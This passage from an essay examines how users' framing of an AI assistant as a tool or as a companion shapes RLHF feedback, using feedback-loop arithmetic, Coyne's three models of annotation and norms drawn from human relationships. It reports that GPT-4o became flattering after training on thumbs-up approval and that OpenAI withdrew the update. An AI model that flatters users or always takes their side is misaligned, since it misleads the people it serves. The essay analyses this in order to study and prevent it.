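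Even a complete loop would not necessarily keep growing. The real figure is unknown, but suppose that whenever the share of users with interlocutor framing rises by 10 percentage points, training makes the next model warm enough to raise the share by another 4. Those 4 points lead to another 1.6, and so on, and the total rise levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If each 10-point rise led to another 10 points or more, the share would keep growing until every user had interlocutor framing.

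Some forces work against this growth. Kirk and colleagues found that the extra appeal of a warm assistant fades over time. Developers can also intervene, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update. OpenAI has since planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer several default personalities. Offering a choice could prevent one group's feedback from shaping the assistant's personality for everyone, but it could also create a separate feedback loop for each personality. A friendly version, for example, could attract users who want a friend and then be trained on their feedback.

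A loop could also run in the opposite direction. If people's choices train a model to sound plainer, more of its users may see it as a tool and stop explaining their corrections. The developer would then have less to learn from.

### Whose framing should count

A developer who finds that framing affects feedback has to decide whether to correct for it. One argument for correcting is that framing distorts the signal. The fee for leaving a flat early is the same whether a tenant wants company or a quick answer, so the tenant's rating of a lease summary should not depend on which they want. One argument against correcting is that framing shows what the user wants the assistant to do. If a user treats the assistant as a companion and complains that it forgot her mother's illness, she is reporting a real failure, even though the same lapse would not matter in a program for summarising leases.

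*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, offers a way to decide between these arguments case by case. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to new cases. In the evidence model, they help designers learn about facts or about a community's views. In the authority model, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system behaves, even if the designers disagree. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for different qualities and choosing the model that suits each one. The last column of the table applies this approach to framing, which Coyne does not discuss.

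| What annotators judge | Role that Coyne recommends | What this implies for framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a medicine dosage is correct | Evidence about facts | Remove its influence |
| Whether language is offensive | Evidence about the community's views | Keep the range of answers from both groups |
| Whether the tone should be excited or neutral | Extension, possibly with evidence about customers | Let the company decide, with users' framing as market research |
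| Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | Authority | Give both groups fair representation |

The roles also require different quality checks. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense under extension but defeats the purpose under authority. Agreement between annotators is a good sign when they judge whether a dosage is correct, but not when the developer wants to know how opinions differ.

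Neither thumbs-up ratings nor the #Keep4o posts meet the standard for authority, because the people who contributed them chose to do so and do not represent users as a whole. Differences in response rates between groups make them even less representative. Ratings can still serve as evidence if the developer is clear about what they show. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, and GPT-4o's flattery came partly from training on such approval without enough to offset it. Coyne leaves open whether confusion about the annotator's role helps explain flattery, but this episode is consistent with that explanation.

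Coyne also warns that companies can use annotators to avoid responsibility, for example by claiming to defer to independent judges while keeping control of the result. A developer could similarly blame users for asking for a flattering model. OpenAI instead wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly."

Judging each quality separately may be harder than Coyne's proposal assumes. He treats tone as something designers may decide for themselves, partly because it has no objectively correct answer. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warmer also made it less accurate. A company that set tone separately could therefore lose the accuracy it had gained from annotators who checked facts, so it would have to test the qualities together after training.

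*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) examines which norms from human relationships should apply to those with AI. Such norms strengthen the case for treating framing as evidence of what a role requires, because people rightly expect different things from a tutor, a secretary and a friend. But this doesn't mean a developer should reward whatever people enjoy in each relationship. Friends are supposed to say when someone owes an apology, so an AI that always takes the user's side also fails by the standards of friendship. On this view, interlocutor framing could justify warmth and a good memory, but not flattery.

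The argument from roles is weaker if the product created the role. A user who wanted help with a spreadsheet may come to see a warm assistant as a friend and sincerely ask for more warmth. If the developer cites that request, it is using an effect of its design to justify the design. Asking people what they want before they use the product can reduce this circularity. Before giving participants an assistant, Kirk and colleagues asked them how far their ideal one would resemble a tool or a friend. A developer could give such answers more weight than answers collected after a month with a warm model, although some people may discover what they want only by using an assistant.
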